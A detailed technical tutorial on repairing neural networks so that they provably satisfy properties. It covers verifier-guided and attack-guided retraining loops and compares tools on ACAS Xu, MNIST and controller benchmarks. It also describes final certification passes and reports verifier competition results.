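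A counterexample to f(x) ≥ 0 is an input where f(x) < 0, but many solvers accept only non-strict inequalities, so the query becomes f(x) ≤ 0. With w = 20, the solver would then return x = 0.61, where f(x) = 0 and the property holds. Running the network on this input shows that it is not a counterexample, but the property remains unproven. Retraining the network to satisfy the property with a small positive margin avoids this problem.

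Some users instead search only for clear violations. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which uses Marabou, typically counts a violation only if the wrong action outscores the others by a given margin. A "proved" result for such a query does not rule out smaller violations.

### Early exit, optimal answers and time limits

A complete verifier returns either a concrete counterexample for retraining or a proof that none exists. An early-exit verifier can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample, while an optimal one must continue until no remaining part of the search space can contain a more severe violation.

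For f with w = 30, the first linear program has its minimum at x = 0.61, and running the network there gives −0.1. An early-exit verifier can then stop without splitting. An optimal verifier has found the same input but cannot yet prove that it is the worst, because its lower bound is still −14.07. It has to split on the second ReLU, after which both halves have a lower bound of −0.1.

An optimal verifier does extra work to give the loop the exact margin and the worst violation. Boetius and colleagues assume in their termination proofs that the loop receives the worst violation. If the verifier is interrupted, it still provides bounds on the margin. The lowest value found so far is an upper bound, and the lowest bound among the open pieces is a lower bound, which limits how bad the remaining violations could be.

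With a time limit, a complete verifier behaves like an incomplete one, since it settles some queries and leaves others open. Tjeng and colleagues allowed 20 minutes per image. On one digit classifier with only 500 ReLUs, their verifier ran out of time on 16% of the images, so they could say only that between 14% and 31% of the images had a violation. An earlier incomplete verifier, specialised for that network, had proved that 372 of the images on which theirs timed out had no violation. A complete verifier therefore won't necessarily prove more within a given time, but it will eventually settle the open queries if the limit is long enough, whereas an incomplete verifier may leave them open however long it is given.

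Changing the network can reduce timeouts more than giving the verifier more time. Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the weights in the first layer of that classifier to zero, and a quarter of those in the second, then rescaled the rest. Timeouts fell from 16% to 3%, while the test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. In a repair loop, this change has to come before the final proof because it alters the weights that the proof covers.

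### Violations that attacks missed

Complete verifiers have found violations that gradient attacks missed since at least 2017, when Tjeng and colleagues compared their verifier with PGD on 11 image classifiers. The verifier found a violation for every image on which PGD had found one, and on every network it also found more. On four digit classifiers of the same design, it settled all 10,000 test images, so the number of misses is exact:

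| Largest allowed change per pixel | Images with a violation | Found by PGD | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 438 | 411 | 27 |
| 0.2 | 1,068 | 954 | 114 |
| 0.3 | 2,579 | 2,270 | 309 |
| 0.4 | 4,898 | 3,922 | 976 |

The last row overstates PGD's success at finding violations, because it includes 2,613 images that the network misclassifies without any change, which require no attack. PGD may have missed as many as 43% of the other 2,285 violations.

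These figures are old and probably exaggerate what a careful attack would miss today. Tjeng and colleagues used only one random start per image when they analyzed the misses. The 2026 competition, where PGD missed nine of 47 violations on ACAS Xu, is a better guide to current tools.

The older study is still useful because it explains which violations PGD misses. PGD's success rate fell sharply when the smallest change that causes an error was close to the largest change allowed. In such cases, gradient descent reaches a violation from only a small part of the box, and a random start is unlikely to land there. A repair loop may well produce cases like this, because retraining removes the easy violations first and can leave small ones near the boundary. Tjeng and colleagues also pointed out that someone could deliberately train a network to have such violations so that it appears robust to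 PGD, which is roughly what SoundnessBench later did.

### Using an inconclusive answer

When an incomplete verifier fails to prove the property, it has still computed something that retraining can use.

The first useful result is a candidate point, the input at which the lower bound is lowest. It may not be a counterexample, so the loop must run the network on it to check. Otherwise, the loop could add a constraint to the training problem that the network already satisfies. On f, the relaxation with k = 0 is lowest at x = 1, where the network outputs 0.2, which is not a violation. A tighter relaxation that uses both k = 0 and k = 1 for the second ReLU is lowest at x = 0.61, which is a violation for w = 30 but not for w = 19.

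The verifier's linear bounds can also be used to choose which input range to split. ProRepair, the tool by Ma and colleagues, multiplies the width of each input's range by the size of that input's coefficients in the bounds, and halves the range with the highest product. On ACAS Xu it repaired all 36 networks this way, with an average of 150 splitting steps. When it halved the widest range instead, it repaired 34 and needed 358 steps.

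Finally, the lower bound is itself a function of the weights, so retraining can raise it directly by gradient descent. This avoids counterexamples altogether, and success comes with a proof. The drawback is that retraining has to compensate for the looseness of the bound as well as the actual violation. On f, each kind of bound can prove the property only up to a certain w:

| Bound | Value at w = 30 | Value at w = 19 | Largest w it can prove |
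|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −23.2 | −14.62 | 0.256 |
| Linear relaxation | −14.07 | −8.84 | 0.420 |
| Linear relaxation, split on the second ReLU | −0.1 | 0.01 | 20 |

Training on the interval bound would cut w from 30 to about a quarter and nearly erase the dip, although cutting w to 20 would have been enough. This repair would remove most of the dip even if the network needed it for its task.

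Ma and colleagues measured how looser bounds affect repair, although their tool uses the bounds to find and check violations and doesn't train on them directly. They tried to make image classifiers robust to changes in a limited number of input values, attempting 50 repairs for each number. With 20 values, 49 repairs succeeded with intervals and 50 with the tightest linear relaxation. With 100 values, the counts were 11 and 48, and with 160 they were 0 and 41. Intervals are therefore a reasonable choice only when the input set is small.

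### Three repairs built around a verifier

Researchers have used verifiers to repair networks in quite different ways, and the word "guarantee" covers different claims in each.

*Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) uses the verifier to search for new weights instead of inputs. The aim is to avoid retraining, which takes a lot of computation and may produce a very different network. The method takes an input that the network gets wrong and looks for the smallest change to the output layer that corrects the network's answer. Because the input is fixed, the values in the last hidden layer are constants, so the output depends linearly on the changes to the weights.

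The proof shows that the output at that input is correct and that the change is minimal. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020) object in *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* that correcting one input is of limited use when there could be many others like it. For example, correcting f only at x = 0.607 leaves the violation at x = 0.61. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (Refaeli and Katz, 2021) extends the approach to several layers and a finite set of inputs, but such a set still doesn't cover a region.

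Dong and colleagues' tool nRepair repairs whole input regions. It first tries to prove the property with DeepPoly, an incomplete verifier based on linear bounds. If the proof fails, nRepair halves the region and tries again on each half. Once it can't split a region further, it uses a mixed-integer solver to find a counterexample in that region. It then picks the neuron whose output has the largest gradient with respect to the violation and replaces that output with a constant that reduces the violation. It repeats this until DeepPoly proves the property on the region or the tool reaches its limits.

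The result is a collection of networks, one for each repaired region, with gates that send each input to the right network. With the gates in place, the proof covers every input in each region that nRepair has repaired. When Dong and colleagues ran repaired image classifiers on ordinary test images without the gates, the largest CIFAR10 network kept only 60% of its original accuracy on average.

Dong and colleagues tested nRepair on 36 violations of ACAS Xu properties, 34 of them violations of φ₂, and report a success rate of 98.46%, which is the average share of regions repaired. Only 32 of the 36 cases were repaired completely. In the other four, some regions remained without a proof, and they suggest raising an alarm when an input falls into one of these. The repaired networks gave the same advisory as the original on 97.5% of the sampled inputs that the original handled correctly. Verification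 took 99.98% of the running time on ACAS Xu, so nRepair calls the verifier only after checking that a change has fixed the known counterexample.

ProRepair produces a single network with the original architecture. In each round, it computes linear bounds over every region of the input set with auto_LiRPA, runs the network on the candidate points and keeps those that are real counterexamples. It then retrains the early layers to map these inputs to internal values for which the unchanged later layers give a correct output. Before the next round, it halves each region where the bounds did not prove the property. It returns a network only when the bounds prove the property on every region, so if auto_LiRPA's bounds are correct, that network satisfies the property on the whole input set.

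ProRepair succeeded on all 36 ACAS Xu networks that Ma and colleagues tried, while APRNN, the best earlier method for repairing regions, succeeded on eight. APRNN forces every ReLU to keep the same on-off state at all corners of a region, which leaves little freedom to find suitable weights. It usually found no solution, even when the input set was cut into more than 500 regions beforehand.

ProRepair achieved this by combining incomplete bounds with a complete verifier. Some cases were too hard for the bounds, so Ma and colleagues also called the complete verifier when the number of regions reached 100, and again each time it doubled. Four networks finished with fewer than 100 regions. The other 32 finished soon after a call was due, with 101 to 142, 202 to 268, or 413 to 445 regions, which suggests that the complete verifier supplied the final proof for most of the networks.

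Ma and colleagues' property is also stricter than φ₂. The original only forbids clear of conflict from having the highest score, while theirs requires it to have the lowest, which makes it the recommended advisory on the entire input set. A network that satisfies the stricter property also satisfies φ₂, so the proofs are still useful. The difference may explain why Ma and colleagues had 36 networks to repair when Dong and colleagues found only 34 that violate φ₂. But the stricter property also makes the repair change more behaviour than φ₂ requires, and Ma and colleagues don't report how often the repaired ACAS Xu networks still agree with the originals. The result of 36 against eight therefore compares how often the two methods reach a proof, not how much of the original behaviour they preserve.

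## Using attacks first and a verifier second in one loop

Attacks usually find violations faster than verifiers do, but only a verifier can end the loop with a proof. A combined loop relies on the attack for as long as it finds violations and then calls the verifier:

1. Attack the current weights. If the attack finds a counterexample, retrain on it and repeat this step.
2. If the attack uses up its budget without finding one, call the verifier on the same weights.
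3. If the verifier returns a counterexample, run the network on it to confirm the violation, retrain, and go back to step 1.
4. If the verifier answers "unknown", call it again with a longer time limit, or stop without a proof.
5. If it answers "proved" for every property, stop and keep exactly these weights.

A weak attack slows this loop but can't make its result wrong, because the proof doesn't depend on how the loop reached the final weights.

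### One repair step by hand

For the three-neuron network f with w = 30, a PGD run that starts at 0.603 and moves in steps of 0.002 reaches x = 0.609, where the output is 0.2 − 0.009 × 30 = −0.07. Retraining on this counterexample requires 0.2 − 0.009w ≥ 0, so w drops to 22.2 and f(0.609) rises to 0.0002. This removes the counterexample and narrows the violating interval from 0.0067 to 0.0020, but f(0.61) is still 0.2 − 0.222 = −0.022.

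If the attack runs again from 0.603, it reaches 0.609, steps over the interval to 0.611, and then alternates between these two points. The output is 0.0002 at both, so the attack finds no violation, although the worst one lies halfway between them. Most other starts inside the dip would still lead to a violation, but there is a 13% chance that 100 random starts all miss the dip. The chance that 100 uniform samples all miss the violation has risen from 51% to 82%.

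The loop now calls the verifier. Splitting on the second ReLU gives a lower bound of −0.022 at x = 0.61, and running the network on that input confirms the violation. If retraining requires an output of at least 0.01 at this point, w drops to 19, and a second call to the verifier proves the property. The attack removed most of the violation, but the repair still took two verifier calls.

An early-exit verifier might have returned 0.6095 instead of 0.61. If retraining requires only 0.2 − 0.0095w ≥ 0, w drops to 21.05 and f(0.61) is about −0.0105, roughly half the previous violation. If every later call also returned the point midway between the edge of the interval and 0.61, the violation would keep halving and never reach zero. Boetius and colleagues prove that a loop with an early-exit verifier can run forever in this way even on the model θ − x, with x between 0 and 1. Requiring a small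 positive output at each counterexample avoids the problem on f. If the required output is 0.01, retraining on 0.6095 lowers w to 0.19/0.0095 = 20, and the property holds.

### SpecRepair and its rivals

SpecRepair follows this procedure with a global optimiser as its attack. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compared three optimisers on the ACAS Xu property φ₂. Differential evolution was the fastest, but they chose SHGO because it found the largest violations and needed few runs of the network. They use SHGO to search for the minimum instead of stopping at the first negative value, because they found that larger violations led to more successful repairs.

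SpecRepair retrains the network using the penalty loss described earlier. When SHGO finds no more counterexamples, SpecRepair calls the verifier ERAN. If ERAN finds a counterexample, SpecRepair uses it for further retraining. If ERAN returns "unknown", the repair ends without a proof.

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compared SpecRepair with nRepair, Goldberger and colleagues' minimal modification, and DL2, which adds logical constraints to the training loss but doesn't prove that the trained network satisfies them. They ran the verifier ERAN on the final networks from all the tools, so each success in the table is a proved repair.

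| Task | Tool | Successes | Median accuracy after repair | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 36 cases | SpecRepair | 28 | 99.5% | 573 s |
| | nRepair | 29 | 87.6% | 10 s |
| | DL2 | 3 | 93.4% | 10,841 s |
| | Minimal modification | 0 | none | 10,832 s |
| Digit images (MNIST), 100 cases | SpecRepair | 100 | 96.0% | 164 s |
| | nRepair | 84 | 97.3% | 36 s |
| | DL2 | 10 | 91.9% | 18,839 s |
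| Colour images (CIFAR10), 100 cases | SpecRepair | 88 | 69.6% | 4,270 s |
| | DL2 | 100 | 61.8% | 26,724 s |

On ACAS Xu, accuracy means how often the repaired network gives the same advisory as the original. SpecRepair preserves the original behaviour much better than nRepair on this benchmark, but it takes far longer and succeeds slightly less often. Dong and colleagues' figure of 97.5% for nRepair covers only inputs that the original network handled correctly, which may partly explain why it is higher. Six of SpecRepair's eight failures on ACAS Xu were timeouts at three hours, and in the other two ERAN returned "unknown" at its default time limit.

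The comparison on images is less clear. In each case, the repaired network must be robust to changes of up to 0.03 per pixel in one image. DL2's times are totals for five runs with different settings, so someone who already knew a good setting would need about 5,300 seconds on CIFAR10, not much more than SpecRepair. DL2 also repaired all 100 CIFAR10 networks. SpecRepair's advantage on CIFAR10 is accuracy. The original network classified only 58.6% of the test images correctly, so the extra training seems to have improved its accuracy as well as repairing it.

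SpecRepair can also make a network robust around several images at once, which matters more in practice than robustness around a single image. On MNIST, it succeeded in all ten cases with 10 images each and in three of four cases with 25. nRepair failed in all of these cases. Median accuracy fell from the original network's 97.8% to about 93%.

One result was much worse than these medians. On the ACAS Xu network N₂,₇, SpecRepair produced a proved repair that agreed with the original on only 14.5% of the sampled inputs. The scores had changed by just 0.15 on average, but the network recommends the advisory with the lowest score, so a small change can alter the recommendation where two scores nearly tie. The loop accepted this network because it stops when the property holds, regardless of accuracy. Users should therefore measure each repaired network's accuracy individually.

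The attack can save only the time that the loop would otherwise spend on verifier calls. The appendix of the SpecRepair paper gives median times for each phase:

| Task | Search for counterexamples | Retraining | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 6.5 s | 13.0 s | 264.7 s |
| MNIST | 1.8 s | 161.1 s | 0.8 s |

The median total time for ACAS Xu is 300 seconds in the appendix but 573 in the main results, so these figures are only a rough guide. Still, verification takes most of the time on ACAS Xu, and each verifier call that the attack makes unnecessary saves minutes. On this MNIST network, which an earlier training method had already made more robust, verification takes less than a second, so only faster retraining would help.

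### How much an attack speeds up the loop

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues write that SpecRepair typically needs the verifier only once. Boetius and colleagues, two of whom also worked on SpecRepair, later tested this more carefully and found that the loop often needed several more verifier rounds after the attack stopped finding violations.

The experiments used four kinds of network. The first was a small convolutional network for MNIST, with 50 cases that each required robustness around 25 images. The second was the 34 ACAS Xu networks that violate φ₂. The third was a 20-neuron network that predicts whether two particles will collide, with 100 cases of ten inputs each. The last was a group of 50 database networks that predict where a key lies in a sorted list and must be within one block of the right position. Each repair had a time limit of three hours on MNIST and ACAS Xu and one hour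 on the smaller networks.

The first experiment compared an optimal verifier with an early-exit one, without any attack. Both were versions of ERAN that returned one counterexample per call, and they differed only in when they stopped searching. On MNIST and ACAS Xu, the optimal verifier usually led to a repair in fewer rounds, but the early-exit verifier was faster overall in most cases because each round took less time. On the two smaller kinds of network, the run times rarely differed by more than 30 seconds.

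The second experiment ran an attack before the early-exit verifier. One attack was BIM (PGD) with ten random starts, and the other was SpecAttack, the optimiser-based search from SpecRepair. The table gives the number of successful repairs. I converted the last three rows from percentages.

| Network | Cases | Optimal verifier only | Early-exit verifier only | BIM first | SpecAttack first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
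| ACAS Xu | 34 | 28 | 34 | not reported | 34 |
| MNIST | 50 | 48 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Database index | 50 | 46 | 46 | 47 | 45 |
| Particle collision | 100 | 90 | 90 | 89 | 88 |

Repair with the optimal verifier failed on six ACAS Xu networks, all because of timeouts. On the two smaller kinds of network, results differed between tools because retraining sometimes removed the counterexamples from one tool but not those from another. Median accuracy after repair was nearly the same whichever tool supplied the counterexamples.

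On MNIST, starting with BIM was the fastest method in 70% of cases. The early-exit verifier alone was fastest in 26%, starting with SpecAttack was fastest in 2%, and the optimal verifier was never fastest. In the remaining 2%, the two best methods finished within 30 seconds of each other. BIM found counterexamples about ten times faster than the early-exit verifier, and the violations it found could be larger. BIM can therefore reduce the number of retraining rounds, as an optimal verifier does, without the long search.

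On ACAS Xu, BIM generally found no counterexamples. PGD did much better on these networks in the 2026 verifier competition, so BIM's settings may be partly responsible. SpecAttack found counterexamples about ten times faster than the verifier, but the repair as a whole gained less speed than this suggests, because it sometimes needed more rounds and the final verifier calls sometimes took longer than they did without the attack.

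Neither attack saved time on the two smaller kinds of network, because the verifier was already fast. SpecAttack was also a poor choice for MNIST, since its run time grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

These results are partly evidence against prioritizing the worst violation, as SpecRepair does. Large violations reduce the number of rounds, but waiting for a verifier to find the largest one usually takes more time than it saves. Large violations are worth using when an attack can find them quickly, and otherwise whatever counterexample the early-exit verifier returns is a sensible choice.

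### Loops for learned controllers

Recent work on learned control also uses attacks first and verifiers second. The aim is to prove that a controller brings a system, such as a drone, back to a target state. The usual proof needs a *Lyapunov function* V, a number computed from the system's state that keeps falling until the system reaches the target. The property to prove is that V falls at every state in a given region.

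*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) trains one network as the controller and another as V. The first stage produces a controller that mostly works. In the second, PGD searches for states where V does not decrease, and retraining penalises them. Training stops once PGD has found no such states for a set number of rounds, and the verifier α,β-CROWN then checks the result.

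If α,β-CROWN finds a remaining violation, the method shrinks the region to exclude it, without changing the weights. The verifier doesn't have to repeat its work, because whatever it has proved for the larger region also holds for the smaller one. This approach suits problems where any large stable region is useful, but it wouldn't suit ACAS Xu, where shrinking the input set would leave some encounters without a guarantee.

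The strongest check that the trained controllers passed depended on the number of state variables:

| System | State variables | Strongest check passed | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six simple settings, including a pendulum | 2 | Proof | 3 to 4 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | Proof | 76,443 s (21 hours) |
| Quadrotor moving in a plane | 6 | PGD found nothing, plus a proof that the system cannot leave a smaller region | 209,504 s (58 hours) |
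| Two other aircraft models | 6 | PGD found nothing | none |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | Simulated trajectories all reached the target | none |

The last row shows why the attack used in a loop shouldn't also determine when to stop. Even after prolonged retraining, longer PGD runs with more restarts often still found violations, although more than a million simulated trajectories all reached the target. Simulation was also too weak a check on the smaller systems. After the first stage alone, every controller for the cart and the planar quadrotor passed the simulation test but failed the PGD test. With the second stage added, they all passed both tests, and α,β-CROWN proved the property for every cart controller.

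The counterexample loop also failed when Li and colleagues skipped the first stage. Retraining couldn't remove violations as fast as PGD found new ones, and no controller passed any of the checks. So the loop seems to work best on a network that is already close to satisfying its property. If the first attack finds violations almost everywhere, training a new network is probably better than repairing the old one.

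### When to switch and how long to wait

Timing one verifier call on the original network can help decide whether to build a combined loop. If the call takes a few seconds, an attack adds complexity for little gain, as on the particle-collision and database networks. If it takes minutes, the attack should come first.

The loop should switch to the verifier when an attack with fresh random starts and its full budget has found nothing. One failed run is not enough reason to switch, as the run from 0.603 showed. Repeating the attack with a smaller step before switching helps catch narrow violations. Further restarts have diminishing value because the loop needs the verifier anyway.

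After the verifier returns a counterexample, the next attack should start from that input as well as from random ones, because retraining may move the worst violation only slightly or not at all. On f, the worst violation stays at the input 0.61 whatever the value of w, so an attack that starts there finds any remaining violation immediately. A few gradient steps from the verifier's counterexample can also turn a small violation into a larger one before retraining. If the attack misses violations that the verifier then finds for several rounds in a row, running the attack wastes time, and the loop should use the verifier alone.

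The verifier's time limit should depend on the purpose of the call. A call in the middle of the loop is mainly meant to find a counterexample, which is often quick, as it was for most of the ACAS Xu violations that PGD missed in the 2026 competition. A limit of 30 to 60 seconds is a reasonable start. If the verifier returns "unknown", the loop can try a stronger attack and then call the verifier again with a much longer limit.

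Proofs can take far longer than a tool's default time limit. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives a default of 360 seconds for α,β-CROWN and shows how to reduce it to 30 seconds or cap the number of splitting rounds. The proof for the cart took more than 200 times the default, so with that limit the verifier would probably have returned "unknown" for a controller that satisfied its property. The time available for the whole repair should therefore include a reserve for the last verifier call.

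If the penalty weights keep doubling while the same counterexamples remain, the property may conflict with the training data, or the network may be too small to satisfy both. A different set of counterexamples sometimes helps, as it did in experiments by Boetius and colleagues. If accuracy drops sharply in one round, it is better to return to the previous network weights and retrain with smaller penalties. Boetius and colleagues recommend matching the initial penalty weight to the size of the violation.

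### When the verifier and the training program disagree

A loop can also stall when the verifier reports a violation at an input where the training program computes that the property holds. The penalty max(0, −s) is then zero, and doubling its weight has no effect. Since the penalty does nothing to correct the output at that input, the next verifier call may return the same counterexample, and the loop repeats until time runs out.

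This can happen on f when w is just above 20. With w = 20.00001, the output at 0.61 is −0.0000001, which a verifier working in double precision can detect. Many training programs use single precision, which stores 0.60 as roughly 0.60000002. This makes the bump slightly lower, so the program computes an output of about +0.0000001. The verifier therefore reports a violation, but the training program computes no penalty.

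The remedy is to require s to be at least a small positive value c at each counterexample, using the penalty max(0, c − s). Boetius and colleagues set c to 0.0001 when they repaired neural networks. For linear regression models they used 0.01 to reduce floating-point problems. For f, c = 0.0001 gives a penalty of about 0.0001 at the disputed input, and retraining lowers w to 19.99, at which both programs report that the property holds.

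The value of c should be larger than the disagreement between the two programs, which is easy to measure by evaluating s in both at the returned input. A difference of 0.0000002 is ordinary rounding. If the verifier computes −0.5 and the training program +0.3, the two are almost certainly running different networks or checking different properties. Common causes are incorrectly exported weights and inputs that were not rescaled. Increasing c would only hide the error, so the loop should stop until someone has fixed it.

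## The last verification pass and what the finished network can claim

A repair loop can stop because an attack found no counterexamples, because a verifier ran out of time, or because a verifier proved every property. Neither the network file nor its test accuracy shows which of these happened. Whether we can claim that the network satisfies the properties depends on a verifier's results for its final weights.

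### What each kind of loop leaves behind

| Source of counterexamples | Without a final "proved" on every property | With a final "proved" on every property | Extra pass needed for a certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | A bound on the share of violating inputs, if the samples are newer than the weights (0.046% for 10,000 samples, at 99% confidence) | The specification holds on every input | Always |
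| Gradient attack | A failed search, with no bound on how often or how badly the network breaks a property | The specification holds on every input | Always |
| Incomplete verifier | Certificates for the properties it proved on the final weights, and a lower bound on the margin for the others | The specification holds on every input | Only if its last round skipped a property or the network has changed since |
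| Complete verifier | The same as for an incomplete verifier, but a longer run may settle the open properties | The specification holds on every input, and an optimal verifier also gives the exact margin | Only if its last round skipped a property or the network has changed since |

These certificates concern the real-valued model and assume that the verifier is sound.

The third column hardly varies because the choice of loop affects how long a repair takes and how likely the final proof is to succeed, but not what the proof establishes. A network repaired with a crude sampling script and then proved correct has as good a certificate as one repaired with a complete verifier in every round. If the final verification times out on a property, the network has no certificate for that property, even if the loop called a complete verifier for days.

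Without a proof, a sampling loop supports a more precise claim than a gradient-attack loop, even though the gradient attack usually finds more violations. Testing the network on 10,000 fresh uniform samples after a gradient-attack loop finishes combines both benefits. The test takes little time on a small network and gives a statistical bound on the fraction of inputs that cause violations.

### Why the final weights need their own proof

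A failed attack leaves open whether a violation exists, as the violations that PGD missed on ACAS Xu and SoundnessBench showed.

Proofs from earlier rounds don't help either, because a proof applies to one set of weights. Suppose the three-neuron network f has to satisfy two properties. Property A is again f(x) ≥ 0 on [0, 1]. Property B requires the dip to stay deep, with f(x) ≤ 0.05 for x between 0.609 and 0.611.

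With w = 30, the output on B's interval lies between −0.1 and −0.07, so a verifier proves B and finds a violation of A. Retraining then lowers w to 15. The output never falls below 0.05, and the verifier proves A. The log lists both properties as proved, but f(0.609) has risen to 0.2 − 0.009 × 15 = 0.065, which violates B. A loop that rechecks only the property it has just repaired will miss this violation. Any w between about 16.7 and 20 would have satisfied both properties.

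Changes after training can do the same damage. Take the repaired network with w = 19, whose lowest output is 0.01, and store its thresholds 0.60, 0.61 and 0.62 in a coarse number format that allows only multiples of 1/64. They become 0.59375, 0.609375 and 0.625. None of them has moved by more than 0.007, but the bump is now 1/64 high instead of 1/100, and the lowest output is

0.2 − 19/64 ≈ −0.097.

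Storing weights in a coarser format, called quantisation, produces a different network that needs its own proof. So does pruning, which removes small weights. Exporting to another file format is meant to preserve the network, but export errors are common enough to check for.

A less obvious mistake is to keep weights that the proof doesn't cover. Many training programs automatically save the version with the best validation accuracy, which may come from an earlier round than the one that was verified.

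The finished network needs no extra pass if the loop's last verifier call proved every property for its exact weights. When SpecRepair succeeds, it returns a network for which its verifier has just proved every property. Running the same verifier again on the same file would only repeat the calculation.

### The steps of the pass

1. Freeze the weights and export them to the file that the deployed program will load. Compute a checksum of this file, so that others can confirm which network the certificate covers.
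2. Run the training program and the exported file on the same few thousand inputs and compare the outputs.
3. Verify the exported file against every property in the specification, including those that earlier rounds proved.
4. Run the exported file on each counterexample that the verifier returns and on all those that the loop collected earlier.
5. Record the checksum, the specification file, the tool's version and settings, the hardware, and the answer and running time for each property.

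In step 3, the query is a likely source of error. The competition's specification format, VNN-LIB, describes the violation instead of the property. For the ACAS Xu property φ₂, the file has to describe an input on which clear of conflict scores at least as high as every other advisory (running the network is still necessary to rule out a tie). Someone who writes down the property itself will get "violated" for a good network. Swapping the lower and upper limits of an input is a worse mistake, because the input set is then empty and a verifier can correctly "prove" any property of any network.

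Running the same query on the original network catches many of these mistakes. The verifier should return "violated" for each property that network is known to break. If it returns "proved", the query or the tool has an error.

Step 4 tests the proofs against known violations, which takes almost no compute. If an old counterexample still violates a property that the verifier has proved, either the proof is wrong or the verifier checked a different network or property.

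The settings in step 5 matter because one tool can offer several kinds of guarantee. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the verifier NNV included a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. A record that contains only "NNV: proved" would not show whether the property holds on every input or only with high probability.

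### Which counterexamples to accept

A verifier can return a counterexample that narrowly fails to violate the property when someone else runs the network on it. The competition changed its rules for such cases in 2026. Earlier editions had allowed a small tolerance on the specification's constraints, but Ladner and colleagues came to see this as a mistake because it changes the property being checked.

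For the three-neuron network with w = 30, the property f(x) ≥ 0 holds on the input set [0, 0.6066], where the lowest output is 0.002. At x = 0.6067, which is 0.0001 outside the set, the output is −0.001. With an input tolerance of 0.0001, this point would count as a counterexample to a true property, and the organisers would have to accept both "proved" and "violated" as correct.

Under the 2026 rules, the input must satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running exported networks, and ignore whatever output the tool reported. There are three possible results:

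- If the computed output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and it refutes any "proved" from another tool.
- If the output breaks the property only when the organisers allow an error of 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its counterexample doesn't refute anyone else's proof.
- Otherwise, the answer is wrong.

These rules also suit a repair loop. A counterexample that holds without the tolerance goes into retraining. One that depends on the tolerance shows that the margin is too close to zero for the programs to agree on its sign. The remedy is to retrain with a small required margin, as for disagreements between the verifier and the training program. An input that is not a counterexample even with the tolerance points to an error in the tool or the export, and retraining on it would not help.

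Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference output is itself computed with rounding. Using the same software version makes the verdict reproducible, but a different version could still change the verdict in a borderline case.

### After "violated", "unknown" or a timeout

A confirmed violation means the network must be retrained. Checking the remaining properties first, with a short time limit, is worthwhile because one round of retraining can then address all the violations found. Retraining changes the weights, so the proofs from this pass do not apply to the retrained network.

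When an incomplete verifier returns "unknown", the natural next step is to run a complete verifier, because giving the incomplete one more time may not tighten its bounds. Retraining before then is premature, since "unknown" is not evidence of a violation.

Timeouts are common even for the best tools. Ladner and colleagues describe a test of α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries for six image classifiers that had been trained to make such proofs easier. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, 5% of the queries remained undecided, ranging from 1.3% to 14.3% across the networks. If each query independently has a 5% chance of timing out, a specification with ten properties has a 40% chance of at least one timeout.

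Whether a query times out can depend as much on the run as on the network. In *FOCUSBRANCH*, Deng, He and colleagues (2026) present a verifier for robustness against attacks that change only a few pixels. When they repeated one run with the same settings, the number of queries FocusBranch proved rose from 15 to 18, while the number an older tool proved fell from 18 to 12, reversing the comparison. They attribute the difference to small timing variations that affected how the tools split the problem.

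Hardware has a larger effect. FocusBranch proved 1,020 queries with four GPUs and many subproblems running at once. On one GPU, with one subproblem at a time, it proved 432 from the same set of queries within the same time limits. It also skips a query when it estimates that the proof would take more than twice the limit, and counts this as a timeout. It is therefore worth checking the log to see whether the tool attempted a query before treating its timeout as a hard case.

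### Nine proofs and one timeout

Suppose a verifier checks a repaired network against ten properties, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. It proves nine in a total of 40 seconds and times out on property 7.

The network now has certificates for nine of the ten properties in its specification, but property 7 is unproved, so the specification as a whole is not certified. Calling the network "90% verified" would be misleading, because the nine proofs give no information about property 7. Removing that property would make the certificate complete, but only for a weaker specification, and anyone relying on it would need to know that.

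The cheapest next step is a strong attack on property 7 alone, with fresh random starts. If it finds nothing, the verifier can run again on property 7 with a limit of, say, two hours. The other nine proofs remain valid as long as the file doesn't change, so there is no need to repeat them. What happens next depends on the answer:

- "Proved" completes the certificate for the whole specification.
- "Violated" sends the network back to retraining, and all ten properties need new proofs afterwards.
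- After another timeout, the input set can be divided. Halving the ranges of three inputs gives eight boxes, and 15 minutes for each box adds up to another two hours.

Suppose the verifier proves property 7 on seven of the eight boxes. The certificate then covers only those seven. One way to handle the eighth box is to have the deployed program detect inputs from it and raise an alarm or use a simple fallback rule, much as Dong and colleagues suggest for regions that nRepair cannot prove. The guarantee then depends on this extra code as well as the network.

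The verifier may also have computed a lower bound on the margin before it stopped. If the bound is −0.03, the network provably never breaks property 7 by more than 0.03, which may be good enough for some uses. Fresh uniform samples from the last box can also bound the fraction of the box that violates the property. This second bound is statistical, so the record should list it separately from the proofs.

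Retraining the network for a larger margin on property 7 may make the proof easier, but it invalidates the nine finished proofs without guaranteeing the tenth. Those nine took only 40 seconds, so the risk is small. If they had taken a week, it would be better to try dividing the input set first.

### How often verifiers are wrong

The competition provides the best public record of wrong answers. The table shows the 2026 main track results reported by Ladner and colleagues.

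| Tool | Credited "proved" | Credited "violated" | Wrong answers | Where the wrong answers occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | SoundnessBench |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 | |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 | |
| NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 0 | |
| Bright | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 | |
| CORA | 878 | 898 | 1 | SAT ReLU |
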